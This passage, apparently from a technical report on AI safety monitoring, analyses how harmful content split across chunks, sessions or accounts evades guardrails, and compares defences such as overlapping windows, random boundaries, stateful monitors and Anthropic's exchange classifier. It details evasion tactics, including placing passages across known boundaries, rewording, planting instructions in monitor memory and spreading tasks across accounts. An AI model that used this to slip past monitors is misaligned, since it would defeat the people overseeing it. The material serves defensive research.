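If a chunk boundary falls in the middle of a clause, two checkers each read half of it, and each half may look harmless. A defender can prevent this by giving checkers overlapping chunks or by cutting the text at places the author can't predict. Both methods work well when the harm lies in one short passage, but they don't bring chunks 12 and 87 of the hospital report together, which takes a method that uses more resources.

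### Overlapping windows

A window is the stretch of text that a local checker reads at once. Let w be its length in tokens, and let the stride, s, be the number of tokens from the start of one window to the start of the next. Neighbouring windows overlap by w − s tokens. *Chunking Strategies for Multimodal AI Systems* (2025), a survey, notes that a stride equal to w gives ordinary chunks with no overlap, and that a longer stride skips some tokens.

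Every passage of up to w − s + 1 tokens fits entirely within at least one window. To prove this, suppose the passage starts at token p, and let a be the first token of the last window that starts at or before p. The next window starts at a + s, which is after p, so p is at most a + s − 1. A passage of up to w − s + 1 tokens therefore ends no later than token (a + s − 1) + (w − s) = a + w − 1, which is the last token of the window that starts at a.

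The guarantee doesn't cover a passage even one token longer. If such a passage starts at a + s − 1, it runs one token past the end of its window, and the next window starts too late to include its first token.

A text of N tokens needs about N/s windows of w tokens each, so the checkers read about Nw/s tokens in total. Overlap therefore multiplies the reading cost by w/s. For windows of 1,000 tokens, the trade-off looks like this:

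| Stride | Longest passage certain to fit in one window | Reading cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 token | 1× |
| 700 | 301 tokens | 1.43× |
| 500 | 501 tokens | 2× |
| 250 | 751 tokens | 4× |
| 100 | 901 tokens | 10× |

Overlap can keep a passage of a few hundred tokens whole in at least one window with little extra reading, but the extra reading rises steeply as the passage approaches the length of the window. Longer windows are then more efficient. Windows of 2,000 tokens with a stride of 1,000 keep passages of up to 1,001 tokens whole for twice the reading, provided the checker judges 2,000 tokens as well as it judges 1,000.

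### What deployed guardrails do

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, software that checks what goes into and comes out of a language model, can check an answer while the model is still writing it. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the software by default waits for 200 new tokens, adds the 50 tokens before them, and checks all 250. The first check covers tokens 1 to 200 and the second covers tokens 151 to 400. By the formula above, only passages of up to 51 tokens, about two sentences, are certain to fit in one check.

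According to NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer*, chunks of 200 to 256 tokens give the checks better context, while chunks of 128 tokens reduce the delay but risk missing violations that cross from one chunk to the next. It also presents the 50 repeated tokens as a way to detect violations that span several chunks. This works for a short violation that straddles a boundary, but if a violation has two parts 300 tokens apart, no check contains both.

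By default, the user receives each chunk before the checks run on it, so a block stops the rest of the answer but doesn't remove the text already sent. If the last chunk makes the whole answer harmful, the user receives it before the checks can flag it. NVIDIA offers a slower setting that runs the checks first, and recommends it for maximum safety.

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* reports that Prompt Guard 2, the 512-token screening model from the first section, catches 97.5% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1% on a private benchmark of English prompts. Meta advises splitting longer prompts into segments but doesn't mention overlap. A developer who follows this advice literally may cut an attack in half, and the model may well miss each half because it looks only for explicit attempts to override instructions.

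The network company F5 offers a similar filter, which its *Prompt Guard* describes as experimental and not meant for production use. The filter's windows overlap by half their length by default. F5 warns that too much overlap means processing the same tokens repeatedly and may not improve accuracy.

Overlap also gives the checker more windows to judge, which leads to more false alarms. Software for running Prompt Guard on long texts may give the whole text the highest score of any chunk, as DragonHPC's *dragon.ai.inference.prompt guard utils.PromptGuard* documents, so one flagged chunk is enough to flag the text (alarm-if-any). A harmless document of 10,000 tokens makes 20 segments of 512 tokens without overlap, or 39 with half-overlapping windows. If the checker wrongly flags 1% of windows and its errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm on that document rises from 18% to 32%.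 The real increase is probably smaller, because the checker will often make the same mistake on windows that share half their text.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an openly available classifier that handles long inputs in the same way. With 4,096-token windows and a stride of 2,048, it takes four passes to read a 10,000-token input, whereas a checker that reads only the beginning needs one. Because the classifier reads the whole input, an author can't keep a harmful request out of its view by putting harmless filler first.

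The report on HaloGuard also claims that the windows catch a request even when it is spread across the text and each region looks safe. That doesn't follow from the design, because the input passes if every window looks safe. The report's benchmarks test how well HaloGuard classifies prompts, not whether it detects scattered requests. HaloGuard was also trained on inputs of at most 1,200 tokens, so its accuracy on 4,096-token windows may differ from its published scores.

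The table applies the two formulas to the settings in these documents.

| Setting | Tokens in one check | Stride | Longest passage certain to fit | Reading cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, low delay | 70 | 50 | 21 | 1.4× |
| NVIDIA, default | 250 | 200 | 51 | 1.25× |
| NVIDIA, maximum safety | 375 | 300 | 76 | 1.25× |
| Meta, segments without overlap | 512 | 512 | 1 | 1× |
| F5, default | 512 | 256 | 257 | 2× |
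| *HaloGuard 1.0*, long-input example | 4,096 | 2,048 | 2,049 | 2× |

### Random boundaries

Instead of overlapping the windows, a defender can choose the boundaries at random. Suppose software cuts a text into chunks of w tokens, but picks the position of the first boundary at random from w equally likely places. A passage of L tokens has L − 1 gaps between its tokens, and a boundary in any of these gaps cuts it. Since the boundaries are w tokens apart, L − 1 of the w possible positions put a boundary inside the passage, as long as L − 1 is no more than w. The chance of a cut is therefore

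(L − 1)/w.

With 1,000-token chunks and randomly placed boundaries, a 301-token passage has a 30% chance of being cut. If the defender checks the text three times with independent boundaries, the chance that all three passes cut the passage is 0.3³, or 2.7%. But if the boundaries always fall after every thousandth token, an author who knows this can place the passage across one of them every time.

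Cutting at headings or changes of topic is less arbitrary. *Chunking Strategies for Multimodal AI Systems* says such cuts suit texts with abrupt shifts of topic better than sliding windows do. Cutting this way will often keep an honest author's passages whole, but a hostile author decides where the headings go and therefore where the boundaries fall.

Random boundaries are an inefficient way to catch short passages. The three passes over the whole text still miss the 301-token passage 2.7% of the time, whereas overlapping windows with a stride of 700 never miss it and process only 1.43 times the text's length.

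Randomness is more useful for passages that are too long for the overlap guarantee. Suppose windows are 1,000 tokens long with a stride of 500, and a passage is 801 tokens long. If the windows always start in the same places, an author can position the passage so that no window contains all of it. If the defender shifts all the windows by the same random amount, there is a 40% chance that one contains the whole passage. This is because a window can start at any of 200 positions and still contain it, and one window starts every 500 tokens. Two passes with independent random boundaries and no overlap within each pass take the same compute, but the chance that at least one keeps the passage whole is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. The chance is lower because independent passes sometimes cut the text in nearly the same places, which evenly spaced windows avoid.

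A sensible design therefore uses both methods. The defender picks an overlap that covers the passages the check must not miss, then starts the windows at a random point, which takes almost no extra computation.

### What secrecy adds

Random boundaries help only if the author doesn't know them while writing. If they leak, an author can again position the 801-token passage so that no window contains all of it, where before it had a 40% chance of falling whole within one. But the overlap guarantee still holds for passages of up to 501 tokens, because the proof holds wherever the windows start. A defender can publish w and s without weakening that guarantee.

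Secret boundaries may not stay secret for long if they never change. An author who can submit many versions of a text and see the verdicts can gradually infer where the cuts fall, so the defender should choose new boundaries for each check, after the text arrives.

New boundaries give a persistent author new chances, though. If each attempt has a 2.7% chance of being missed, an author who keeps resubmitting the same passage has about an even chance of getting it through within 26 attempts. The defender can prevent this by examining everything else from that author after the first alarm, which requires a checker that remembers earlier submissions (the subject of the next section).

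Changing the boundaries also helps when nobody is trying to evade the check. If the boundaries are fixed, training that rewards drafts for passing may favour those whose faults happen to be split across them. With random boundaries, a short fault falls entirely within a window on most passes, so its position no longer gives the draft a consistent advantage.

### Passages too far apart for any window

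A window can't contain two passages if the stretch of text from the start of the first to the end of the second is longer than the window. In the hospital report, that stretch runs from chunk 12 to chunk 87, or 76 pages, so a ten-page window never contains both clauses, however much the windows overlap and wherever their boundaries fall. Keeping the boundaries secret doesn't help either, because the author only needs to know that the windows are shorter than that stretch.

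The defender can bring distant pages together by shuffling them. Suppose software randomly divides the 100 pages into ten groups of ten, and a checker reads each group as a set. Page 12 shares its group with nine of the other 99 pages, so the chance that page 87 is in the same group is 9/99, or 1/11. After t independent shuffles, the chance that the two have never shared a group is (10/11)^t, which first falls below 5% at t = 32 (4.7%).

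The 32 passes take 3,200 chunk readings. Checking all 4,950 pairs one at a time would take 9,900, because each pair requires reading two chunks. Random regrouping takes about a third as many readings, but on average it leaves about 234 pairs unchecked.

A planned schedule does better. A checker can divide the report into 20 blocks of five pages and read every possible pair of blocks. This takes 190 groups of ten pages, or 1,900 page readings, and every two pages appear together at least once. No schedule with groups of ten can do this in fewer than 1,100 page readings, because each page must appear with 99 others, at most nine at a time, and so must be read at least 11 times. The defender can publish a complete schedule without weakening the check, because it leaves no pair unchecked.

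Harm that depends on three or more pages takes much more checking to find. Once two of the pages land in the same random group of ten, the chance that a third does too is only 8/98. The table shows how quickly the amount of checking grows with the number of pages the harm depends on.

| Pages that must meet | Chance in one pass | Passes for a 95% chance | Chunk readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 11 | 32 | 3,200 |
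| 3 | 1 in 135 | 403 | 40,300 |
| 4 | 1 in 1,867 | 5,593 | 559,300 |

With groups of ten, each additional page that must land in the same group multiplies the number of readings by more than ten. If a group contains a fraction f of the text, the chance that k given pages land in the same group is roughly f^(k−1), so the number of passes needed grows roughly as (1/f)^(k−1). Larger groups slow this growth. With groups of 20, a 95% chance of bringing three given pages together takes 84 passes and 8,400 readings, about a fifth as many as with groups of ten. But regrouping cannot catch harm that accumulates over 40 pages, because no group of ten or 20 can contain them all.

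Secrecy helps again with sets of three clauses. Under the published schedule of paired blocks, an author can put three related clauses in three different blocks, and no group will contain all of them. If the defender instead uses the same 1,900 readings on 19 secret random shuffles, there is a 13% chance that at least one group will contain all three. That is still low, but the author can't reduce it by rearranging the pages.

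Putting pages together only gives the checker a chance to notice a problem. A checker that gets chunks 12 and 87 in the same group also gets eight unrelated pages, and no hint that "trial operation" matters. The software should keep the page numbers and the original order within each group, or the checker may miss harm that depends on sequence.

Shuffling may also increase false alarms, since a page that makes sense in its original place can look strange next to pages from other chapters. Even without that effect, 32 passes produce 320 group verdicts. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of harmless groups and its errors are independent, about 96% of harmless reports will be flagged at least once. Reducing that to 5% requires a checker that wrongly flags only about one harmless group in 6,200.

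### Split-Detect

A different approach, used in network security, is to look for signs that someone has split a known piece of content. Data travels over the internet in packets, and security devices search them for signatures, which are strings of characters that identify known attacks. A sender can split a signature across several packets so that none contains all of it. The usual defence, which a later section covers, is to put the traffic back together before searching it, but this takes a lot of memory on a fast network because a device may have to follow a million connections at once.

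Varghese, Fingerhut and Bonomi (2006), in *Detecting Evasion Attacks at High Speeds without Reassembly*, proposed splitting the signature in advance. In their system, Split-Detect, a fast device searches each packet for any piece of the signature. When it finds one, it diverts the connection to a slower device that reassembles the traffic and checks it properly.

Suppose the signature has 16 characters and the defender divides it into four pieces of four. Any seven consecutive characters of the signature contain at least one complete piece, so a sender who wants to keep complete pieces out of every packet can put at most six consecutive characters in each. Because the signature is one unbroken string, the packets that carry its middle parts can contain nothing else. The fast device will therefore detect either a complete piece or a run of unusually small packets.

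Harmless connections also send small packets, so the fast device doesn't divert a connection because of just one. It counts small packets that belong close together in the data or are separated by out-of-order packets, and diverts the connection when the count reaches one less than the number of pieces. Varghese and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the two devices together always block a connection before the complete signature gets through.

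Their main assumptions are restrictive. Receiving computers must reject packets that contradict earlier ones, which would require changing their software. The slower device has to act on the middle pieces alone, because it may never see the first and last. The signature must be an exact string or a pattern of fixed length.

In simulations on real traffic with 40-character signatures, the fast device kept records on about 5% of connections and diverted 8% to 12% of the traffic. The true figures could be higher, because the simulations counted suspicious packets but didn't search for the pieces. The amount diverted depends heavily on which pieces are chosen. For example, "HELO" is part of the greeting in a common email protocol, so using it as a piece would divert every connection using that protocol.

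Varghese and colleagues also suggest redesigning the transmission rules so that each packet repeats the last few characters of the one before. By the overlap guarantee described at the start of this section, any string no longer than the repeated part would then appear whole in some packet.

Split-Detect avoids a weakness of the pipelines in the first section, where a text with no suspicious chunk never reaches the stronger checker. Its fast device only needs to ensure that every known attack leaves something that triggers a diversion, so it doesn't have to recognise the attack from one packet.

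Only half of this guarantee carries over to ordinary text. A scanner given a credential could search for short pieces of it as well as the whole, and so catch some splits that a search for the whole string would miss. But the small packets are conspicuous because the receiver joins the data by a fixed rule, which leaves no room for other text between the parts. A person or an AI system assembling pieces of a document can ignore the text between them, so a fragment of a credential can appear in a message of normal length. The loophole in the hospital report is even harder to catch, because it has no fixed wording to search for, and pages 12 and 87 are no shorter than the rest.

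## What does a monitor that remembers earlier pieces add?

Unlike a local checker, which judges each chunk on its own, a stateful monitor uses information from earlier chunks or sessions when it judges later ones. It can therefore react to a pattern that no single piece shows. Split-Detect's count of small packets is a simple example. Memory also helps against an author who keeps resubmitting a text after an alarm.

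A monitor that remembers earlier pieces, called a stateful monitor, matters most when the pieces arrive at different times. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) describes a 2025 case in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against thirty targets. They divided the operation into small tasks that looked innocent, and Anthropic identified the misuse later by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. A stateful monitor is meant to connect such evidence while the operation is still under way.

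### Four kinds of memory

The simplest memory is a running score that rises when a piece looks suspicious. It takes almost no storage, but it doesn't record what was suspicious, so it can't show how two pieces fit together.

A rolling summary is a short description of the text so far, which a model rewrites after each piece. It keeps some of the meaning but, like a summary of summaries, can lose details.

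A store of suspicious excerpts keeps the original wording of selected pieces. If the store holds chunk 12 of the hospital report when chunk 87 arrives, a checker can read the two clauses side by side. But the monitor has to select chunk 12 first, even though that chunk looks ordinary.

The remaining kind is a record of where data came from. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) describes an agent that reads a secret in one session, condenses it into a neutral summary in another, and sends the summary outside in a third. The summary's text may not reveal its origin, but a label attached to the data would. The next section covers this tracking.

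### Why adding up weak signals works

Suppose a checker gives each piece of a text a suspicion score. In harmless texts, the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In harmful texts, the curve has the same shape but a mean of 0.4. The scores are independent in both cases. A single score does little to distinguish harmful texts from harmless ones, because the two curves mostly overlap.

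A monitor that remembers earlier pieces can add up their scores. Over 25 pieces, the mean total is 0 for harmless texts and 25 × 0.4 = 10 for harmful ones. The standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of pieces, so it is √25 = 5. The mean harmful total is therefore two standard deviations above the mean harmless one. A threshold of about 8.2, which is 1.645 standard deviations above zero, flags 5% of harmless texts and about 64% of harmful ones.

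Alarm-if-any has to meet the same 5% limit on false alarms across all 25 pieces, so each piece may cause a false alarm only 0.2% of the time. This requires a threshold of 2.87 for a single score. A piece of a harmful text passes that threshold 0.67% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the 25 does is about 16%.

The table gives the recall of both rules in this and three other cases, always with a false-positive rate of 5%.

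| Scores in harmful texts | Summing | Alarm-if-any |
|---|---|---|
| 25 pieces, each shifted by 0.4 | 64% | 16% |
| 100 pieces, each shifted by 0.4 | 99% | 18% |
| 25 pieces, one shifted by 4 and the rest by 0 | 20% | 88% |
| 25 pieces, none shifted | 5% | 5% |

A monitor that adds up scores across pieces works much better on longer texts, because the evidence grows faster than the noise. A monitor that flags a text when any single piece scores above a threshold barely improves, because it has to raise that threshold as the number of pieces grows.

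The result reverses in the third row. When one piece carries all the evidence, summing adds the noise of the other 24 and makes that evidence harder to detect. Alarm-if-any corresponds to what statisticians call the max test, which looks only at the most extreme result. Li and Fithian (2020), in *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals*, study signals that are weak and present in only a few places. Earlier work had found that other tests beat the max test when all the signals are equally strong. Li and Fithian show that if the strengths vary enough, so that a few signals stand out, no test has a better detection limit than the max test.

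In the last row, the scores have the same distribution in harmful and harmless texts, so their total does too, and both rules flag 5% of each. This is the case where the total variation distance is zero and no local checker beats chance. A monitor can't do better by remembering more of these scores, but it might by remembering the pieces themselves, as with the two secret shares.

Real scores are rarely independent. A user with an unusual writing style may get slightly higher scores on every piece, even when the content is harmless. If every pair of scores in the 25-piece example has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the total rises from 5 to 9.2, and the recall from summing the scores falls from 64% to 29%.

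The monitor also has to add up the right scores. If the scores of 75 pieces from harmless users are added to those of the 25 harmful ones, recall drops to 26%. With 2,475 harmless pieces, recall is 7%, barely above the false-positive rate. Much of the work on stateful monitors is about finding the pieces that belong together.

### Running scores

A plain total has a weakness when a monitor follows someone for a long time. A hundred innocent messages with low scores can drag the total so far down that later suspicious messages never bring it up to the threshold. The CUSUM method (short for cumulative sum), which dates from 1954, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero. *SafeDream* (2026) applies it to conversations with the formula

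Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ),

where Λₜ is the evidence of harm in message t, κ is the average for harmless conversations, and G starts at zero.

For example, suppose the alarm sounds at 1.5. Two harmless messages are each 0.5 below the average, and the next four are each 0.4 above it. The score stays at 0 for the first two, then rises to 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, which sets off the alarm. A plain total would have been −1 after the first two messages and only 0.6 after all six.

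Averaging fails for a different reason, which is that the alarm threshold stays the same however long the conversation gets. In *Peak + Accumulation*, Corll (2026) points out that if every message scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 after one message or twenty. An alarm set at 0.7 would never go off. If the threshold falls as the conversation gets longer, an average can do exactly what a sum does.

Corll designed a formula for filters that sit between an application and a language model and must decide whether to block a conversation without calling another model. The filter searches each message for suspicious phrases and scores the message. The conversation's score is its highest message score, plus 0.45 times the share of messages that matched any phrase, plus 0.15 for each additional type of phrase. The formula also adds one bonus when scores keep rising and another when requests repeat. Four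 messages that each score 0.5 for the same type give 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, which the filter blocks. If only one of four messages matches, with a score of 0.3, the total is about 0.41 and the conversation passes.

On 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations, the formula had a recall of 90.8% and a false-positive rate of 1.20%. But Corll composed nearly all of the attacks from a collection of known adversarial phrases, which suits a filter that searches for phrases. On two other sets of attacks with innocuous wording, its recall was 0%, because none of the messages matched a pattern and there was nothing to accumulate. This is an example of the table's zero-shift case in real data.

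The formula also uses the share of suspicious messages, not their number, so twenty in a row score no higher than four in a row. Harmless messages in between lower the score. Fifteen of the 54 missed attacks began with harmless messages that lowered their scores in this way.

### Following one conversation

A language model can judge how messages relate instead of only adding up their scores. Yueh-Han, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. After each request, a small model judges whether the requests so far together serve a harmful goal. If so, the monitor can stop the conversation before the remaining steps.

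The researchers' dataset covers question answering, image generation and agent tasks. Splitting a harmful task into steps succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-4o. With carefully written instructions, a lightweight monitor reached a defence success rate of 93%, better than the reasoning model o3-mini in the same role. The monitor remained effective when they inserted unrelated tasks between the steps.

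This design depends on the steps arriving in one conversation. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, tested a monitor of this type on a stream that mixed requests from many users and didn't identify the senders. It still caught a fair share of the attacks, but it wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless requests. This test was much harsher than the monitor was built for, since neighbouring requests in the stream were usually unrelated.

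A service that requires accounts can apply the same idea across a user's conversations. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) defines a stateful defence that keeps a buffer of each user's past queries and the replies to them, and blocks the user if the accumulated evidence points to misuse.

### Keeping only the most suspicious excerpts

Most of a long history is harmless, and the more of it a model reads, the more easily it overlooks the harmful parts. Azarafrooz therefore tested a store that holds up to 50 excerpts. A ranking program scores each new message by how surprising it is and discards the lowest-ranked entry when the store is full. A language model then reads only the stored excerpts.

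The test had 26 attacks, each spread over many sessions, and 28 harmless cases, half of which resembled attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them in three ways. Azarafrooz then had another model reword the sessions that looked suspicious on their own, and repeated the test.

| What the model read | Attacks caught | Caught after rewording | Ordinary harmless cases flagged | Attack-like harmless cases flagged |
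|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The full history | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| The 50-excerpt store | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The store did best after the rewording and raised the fewest false alarms. Azarafrooz warns that the numbers are too small to give more than a rough indication, and all the cases are synthetic.

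The store's lead came mostly from the 14 reworded attacks in which at least one session still looked suspicious by itself. It caught 13 of these, compared with eight for the full history. The model that read one session at a time missed the other 12 attacks, which most needed memory. The store and the full history did about equally well on those, catching six and five. So the store's main advantage in this test was to keep a visible clue from getting lost among harmless sessions.

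A store of this kind also requires repeated computation. Language models can reuse earlier computation as long as the beginning of their input stays the same, but the ranking reorders the store as new messages arrive. On average, only 44% of the store could be reused from one check to the next.

### A monitor that works across accounts

Brown and colleagues built a monitor for the harder case in which the pieces come from different accounts. Account names don't show which pieces belong together, so the monitor groups them by content. Each new request goes through four steps.

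1. A standard monitor reads the request with its conversation and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model turns the text into a list of numbers, chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The system compares this list with the average list of each existing cluster, a group of related conversations from any account. The request joins the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough. The cluster keeps its suspicious excerpts in a buffer.
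4. If the evidence is strong enough, the system sends the new request and the most suspicious related excerpts to a second model. That model judges them together and decides whether to allow the request.

Comparing requests with clusters keeps the third step fast. A service with 100,000 past conversations in 500 clusters makes 500 comparisons for a new request instead of 100,000.

A request that looks suspicious, but not suspicious enough to refuse, can trigger the last step, and so can a cluster that has built up enough evidence. To judge a cluster, the system adds its highest few scores. The total must pass a threshold, and each of those scores must reach a minimum. With three scores and a threshold of 1.5, for instance, excerpts scoring 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 would trigger a review, although none of them would alone. Adding only the top scores is a compromise between adding all of them, which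 lets scores from harmless pieces obscure the signal, and raising an alarm when any single score is high, which misses moderate signals.

The second model's instructions are to give more weight to related evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one, and not to refuse a request merely because it mentions security flaws.

### How much it improves detection

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues built a system that divides cybersecurity exercises among AI agents in separate accounts. A standard monitor caught these attacks only a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack. The researchers then mixed the attacks into harmless records of coding agents and web assistants, using 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one harmful request.

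| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 times | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The improvement is moderate. The stateful monitor still missed about a third of the attacks in the last row. With a more sensitive setting and 100 times as much harmless traffic, it caught 85.0% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 4.30%, compared with 9.01% for the standard monitor at the same catch rate. It also raised the alarm about 30% earlier in an attack, which is valuable because the steps before a refusal have already succeeded.

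Around 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with the standard monitor, since few of them reached the second model.

Brown and colleagues say that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, but the figures in the table don't clearly show this. The gain is about 11 points with the larger traffic and 6 to 12 points with the smaller, though the false-positive rates differ. In the table, both monitors catch fewer attacks when more harmless conversations surround the attacks. One likely reason is that the clusters fill up with harmless look-alikes, as in the calculation with 75 extra harmless pieces.

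False alarms also become the larger problem. In a test stream with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 1.47% means refusals in about 400 harmless conversations, more than there were harmful ones. Real services probably have a far smaller share of attacks.

Most of the harmless traffic was ordinary programming and web use, so the results give less evidence about whether the monitor can distinguish an attack from legitimate security work.

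Grouping by content could help with the hospital report too. Both clauses concern lifts in trial operation, so an embedding model would probably place chunks 12 and 87 in the same cluster. If the 100 pages formed ten clusters of ten, a checker would compare 450 pairs instead of 4,950. But the system currently sends excerpts to the second model only if they look somewhat suspicious, and neither page does. A reviewer of long reports would have to compare the pages in each cluster regardless of their suspicion scores.

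### The red-team exercise

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. They could see the suspicion scores and clusters, which outsiders normally couldn't, and could clear the monitor's memory to start again.

Their attempts fell into four groups. Some spread a task over several accounts, some divided it within one conversation, and some presented it as routine programming work. Others tried to mislead the second model directly, for example by falsely claiming that someone had approved the request.

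In the exercise, related pieces sometimes landed in different clusters because they used different names for the same thing, which delayed the review. The hospital report would have the same problem if chunk 87 used the term "observation year" instead of "trial operation". Brown and colleagues responded by letting each request belong to several related clusters.

The other fault was that ambiguous excerpts stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms about later requests. The improved version removes duplicates and shows the second model only the most suspicious excerpts. This reduces the problem, but a person's request can still be refused partly because of what other people wrote earlier.

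The monitor caught all 29 sessions that divided a task within one conversation, and 528 of the 644 sessions (82%) that tried to mislead the second model. Because the team attacked successive versions, these figures may not describe the final one.

The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it wasn't designed to do. People who try to get around a model's refusals tend to reuse variations of the same text, even under a new user name, and these variations fall into one cluster. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, whereas more activity within a single conversation helped only at first.

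### What memory costs

Memory gives an author a new way to influence the monitor. A passage that manipulates a page-by-page checker affects only one verdict, but a monitor with memory may save the passage and show it to the second model during later decisions. Azarafrooz also describes how harmless-looking messages from separate sessions can form an instruction to the monitor once it reads them together. Brown and colleagues tell the second model to treat all stored text as untrusted, but this isn't fully reliable, since 116 sessions still got past it.

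A monitor can avoid this by storing no readable text. TwinGate stores only embeddings, which no language model reads, so planted instructions have no model to influence. It uses two embedding models. One represents the literal meaning of a request. Sun and colleagues trained the other to place the parts of one malicious task close together, even if their subjects differ. TwinGate blocks a new request if this second model places it very close to an earlier one.

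In tests, TwinGate interrupted more than 76% of malicious tasks it hadn't seen in training, with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. On average it first stepped in at the second or third request, so some answers had already gone out. Sun and colleagues also tested whether someone could plant misleading entries in the memory to make TwinGate block innocent users. They based the entries on the exact requests that harmless users were about to make, and the false-positive rate stayed at about 0.2%.

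A monitor can remember only a limited number of requests. TwinGate ran well with 6 million stored requests on one graphics processor but slowed sharply at 7 million. At its top speed of 1,700 requests per second, 6 million requests arrive in about an hour. Merging similar entries lets the memory cover a longer period. Detection held up when the memory had room for only a quarter of the traffic, so 6 million entries could cover about four hours at that speed, but it declined noticeably at 15%. A service can buy more storage, but a patient enough author may still spread the pieces over a longer period than the memory covers.

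Keeping everything forever would also conflict with users' privacy, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. The concern is greater for a monitor that stores excerpts, because a model, and perhaps later a human reviewer, reads one person's words to judge another person's request.

Even unlimited memory can't always reveal who will combine the pieces. Suppose three accounts each ask an ordinary question. They may belong to three strangers, or to one person who will put the answers together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove that if the service sees the same requests and account details in both cases, any monitor that relies on them must treat both cases the same way. It can then block more attacks only by refusing more people who want the same help for harmless reasons. In their set of 91 tasks, even an ideal monitor would have to refuse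 17.5% of such harmless requests to stop every attack. Ten monitors they tested, including adaptations of TwinGate and of Brown and colleagues' design, either failed to stop the attacks or refused too many harmless requests. They conclude that a service needs something besides better memory, such as reliable proof of identity, a cost for opening new accounts, or control over how people use the answers.

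This limit doesn't apply when an overseer reviews an AI system's own report, because all 100 pages have the same known author and belong to the same document. The monitor still has to detect how the pages fit together.

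## Does the problem disappear if the checker reads everything?

If all 100 pages of a report are available at once, a defender can avoid many of the methods described so far by giving the whole report to one checker. In principle, the best whole-text checker does at least as well as the best local one, because it could still choose to look at page 12 alone. The total variation distance between harmful and harmless texts, used in the earlier bound, is never smaller for the whole text than for a part, and it can be much larger. When a secret bit is split into two shares, the distance is 0 for each share alone and 1 for the pair.

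In practice, the checker also has to recognise the attack, and Hu and Wang found that monitors could still miss it even when they saw every fragment.

### One classifier for both sides of a conversation

In Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, one classifier read the user's prompt and another read Claude's answer without seeing the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains how harmful content got past them. A request scattered through a long, otherwise harmless prompt could pass the first classifier. An answer in coded language could pass the second, because only the prompt explained the code.

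Their replacement, the exchange classifier, first reads the prompt alone. It then checks the answer in batches of tokens as Claude writes it, each time with the whole conversation so far as context. This gives it a second chance to catch a harmful request that was split into fragments, because Claude has to put the fragments together to answer, and the beginning of the answer often shows that it is doing so.

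Anthropic paid outsiders to attack several versions of the system by trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals in real traffic | Relative computing cost |
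|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system, with internal probes | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers found less than half as many vulnerabilities per attempt in the exchange classifier as in the separate classifiers, but the counts are small. If both systems were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time, given its share of the attempts. The systems also guarded different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this affects the comparison much.

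The exchange classifier also took longer to beat. Four attacks got all eight questions answered against the separate classifiers, after an average of 27 hours of work. Only one did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

Anthropic reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% in the original published system to 0.050%. The drop is only about a third when measured against the version of the older design in the table, which had a rate of 0.073%.

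### Making the whole view affordable

The cascade sends every exchange to a small classifier and only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The small one costs about a third as much to run and passes on about 10% of exchanges. The average cost per exchange is 1/3 + 0.1 ≈ 0.43 times the cost of using the larger classifier on everything. The small classifier accounts for about 77% of that, so reducing its cost would save the most.

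The final system's first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that multiplies the numbers inside the working model by fixed weights and adds up the results to get a suspicion score. The model has already computed those numbers to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

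A probe uses the model's internal state at one position in the text at a time, but it isn't a local checker in the sense used here, because that state depends on all the earlier text. If the model has connected two distant passages, the probe may be able to detect the connection.

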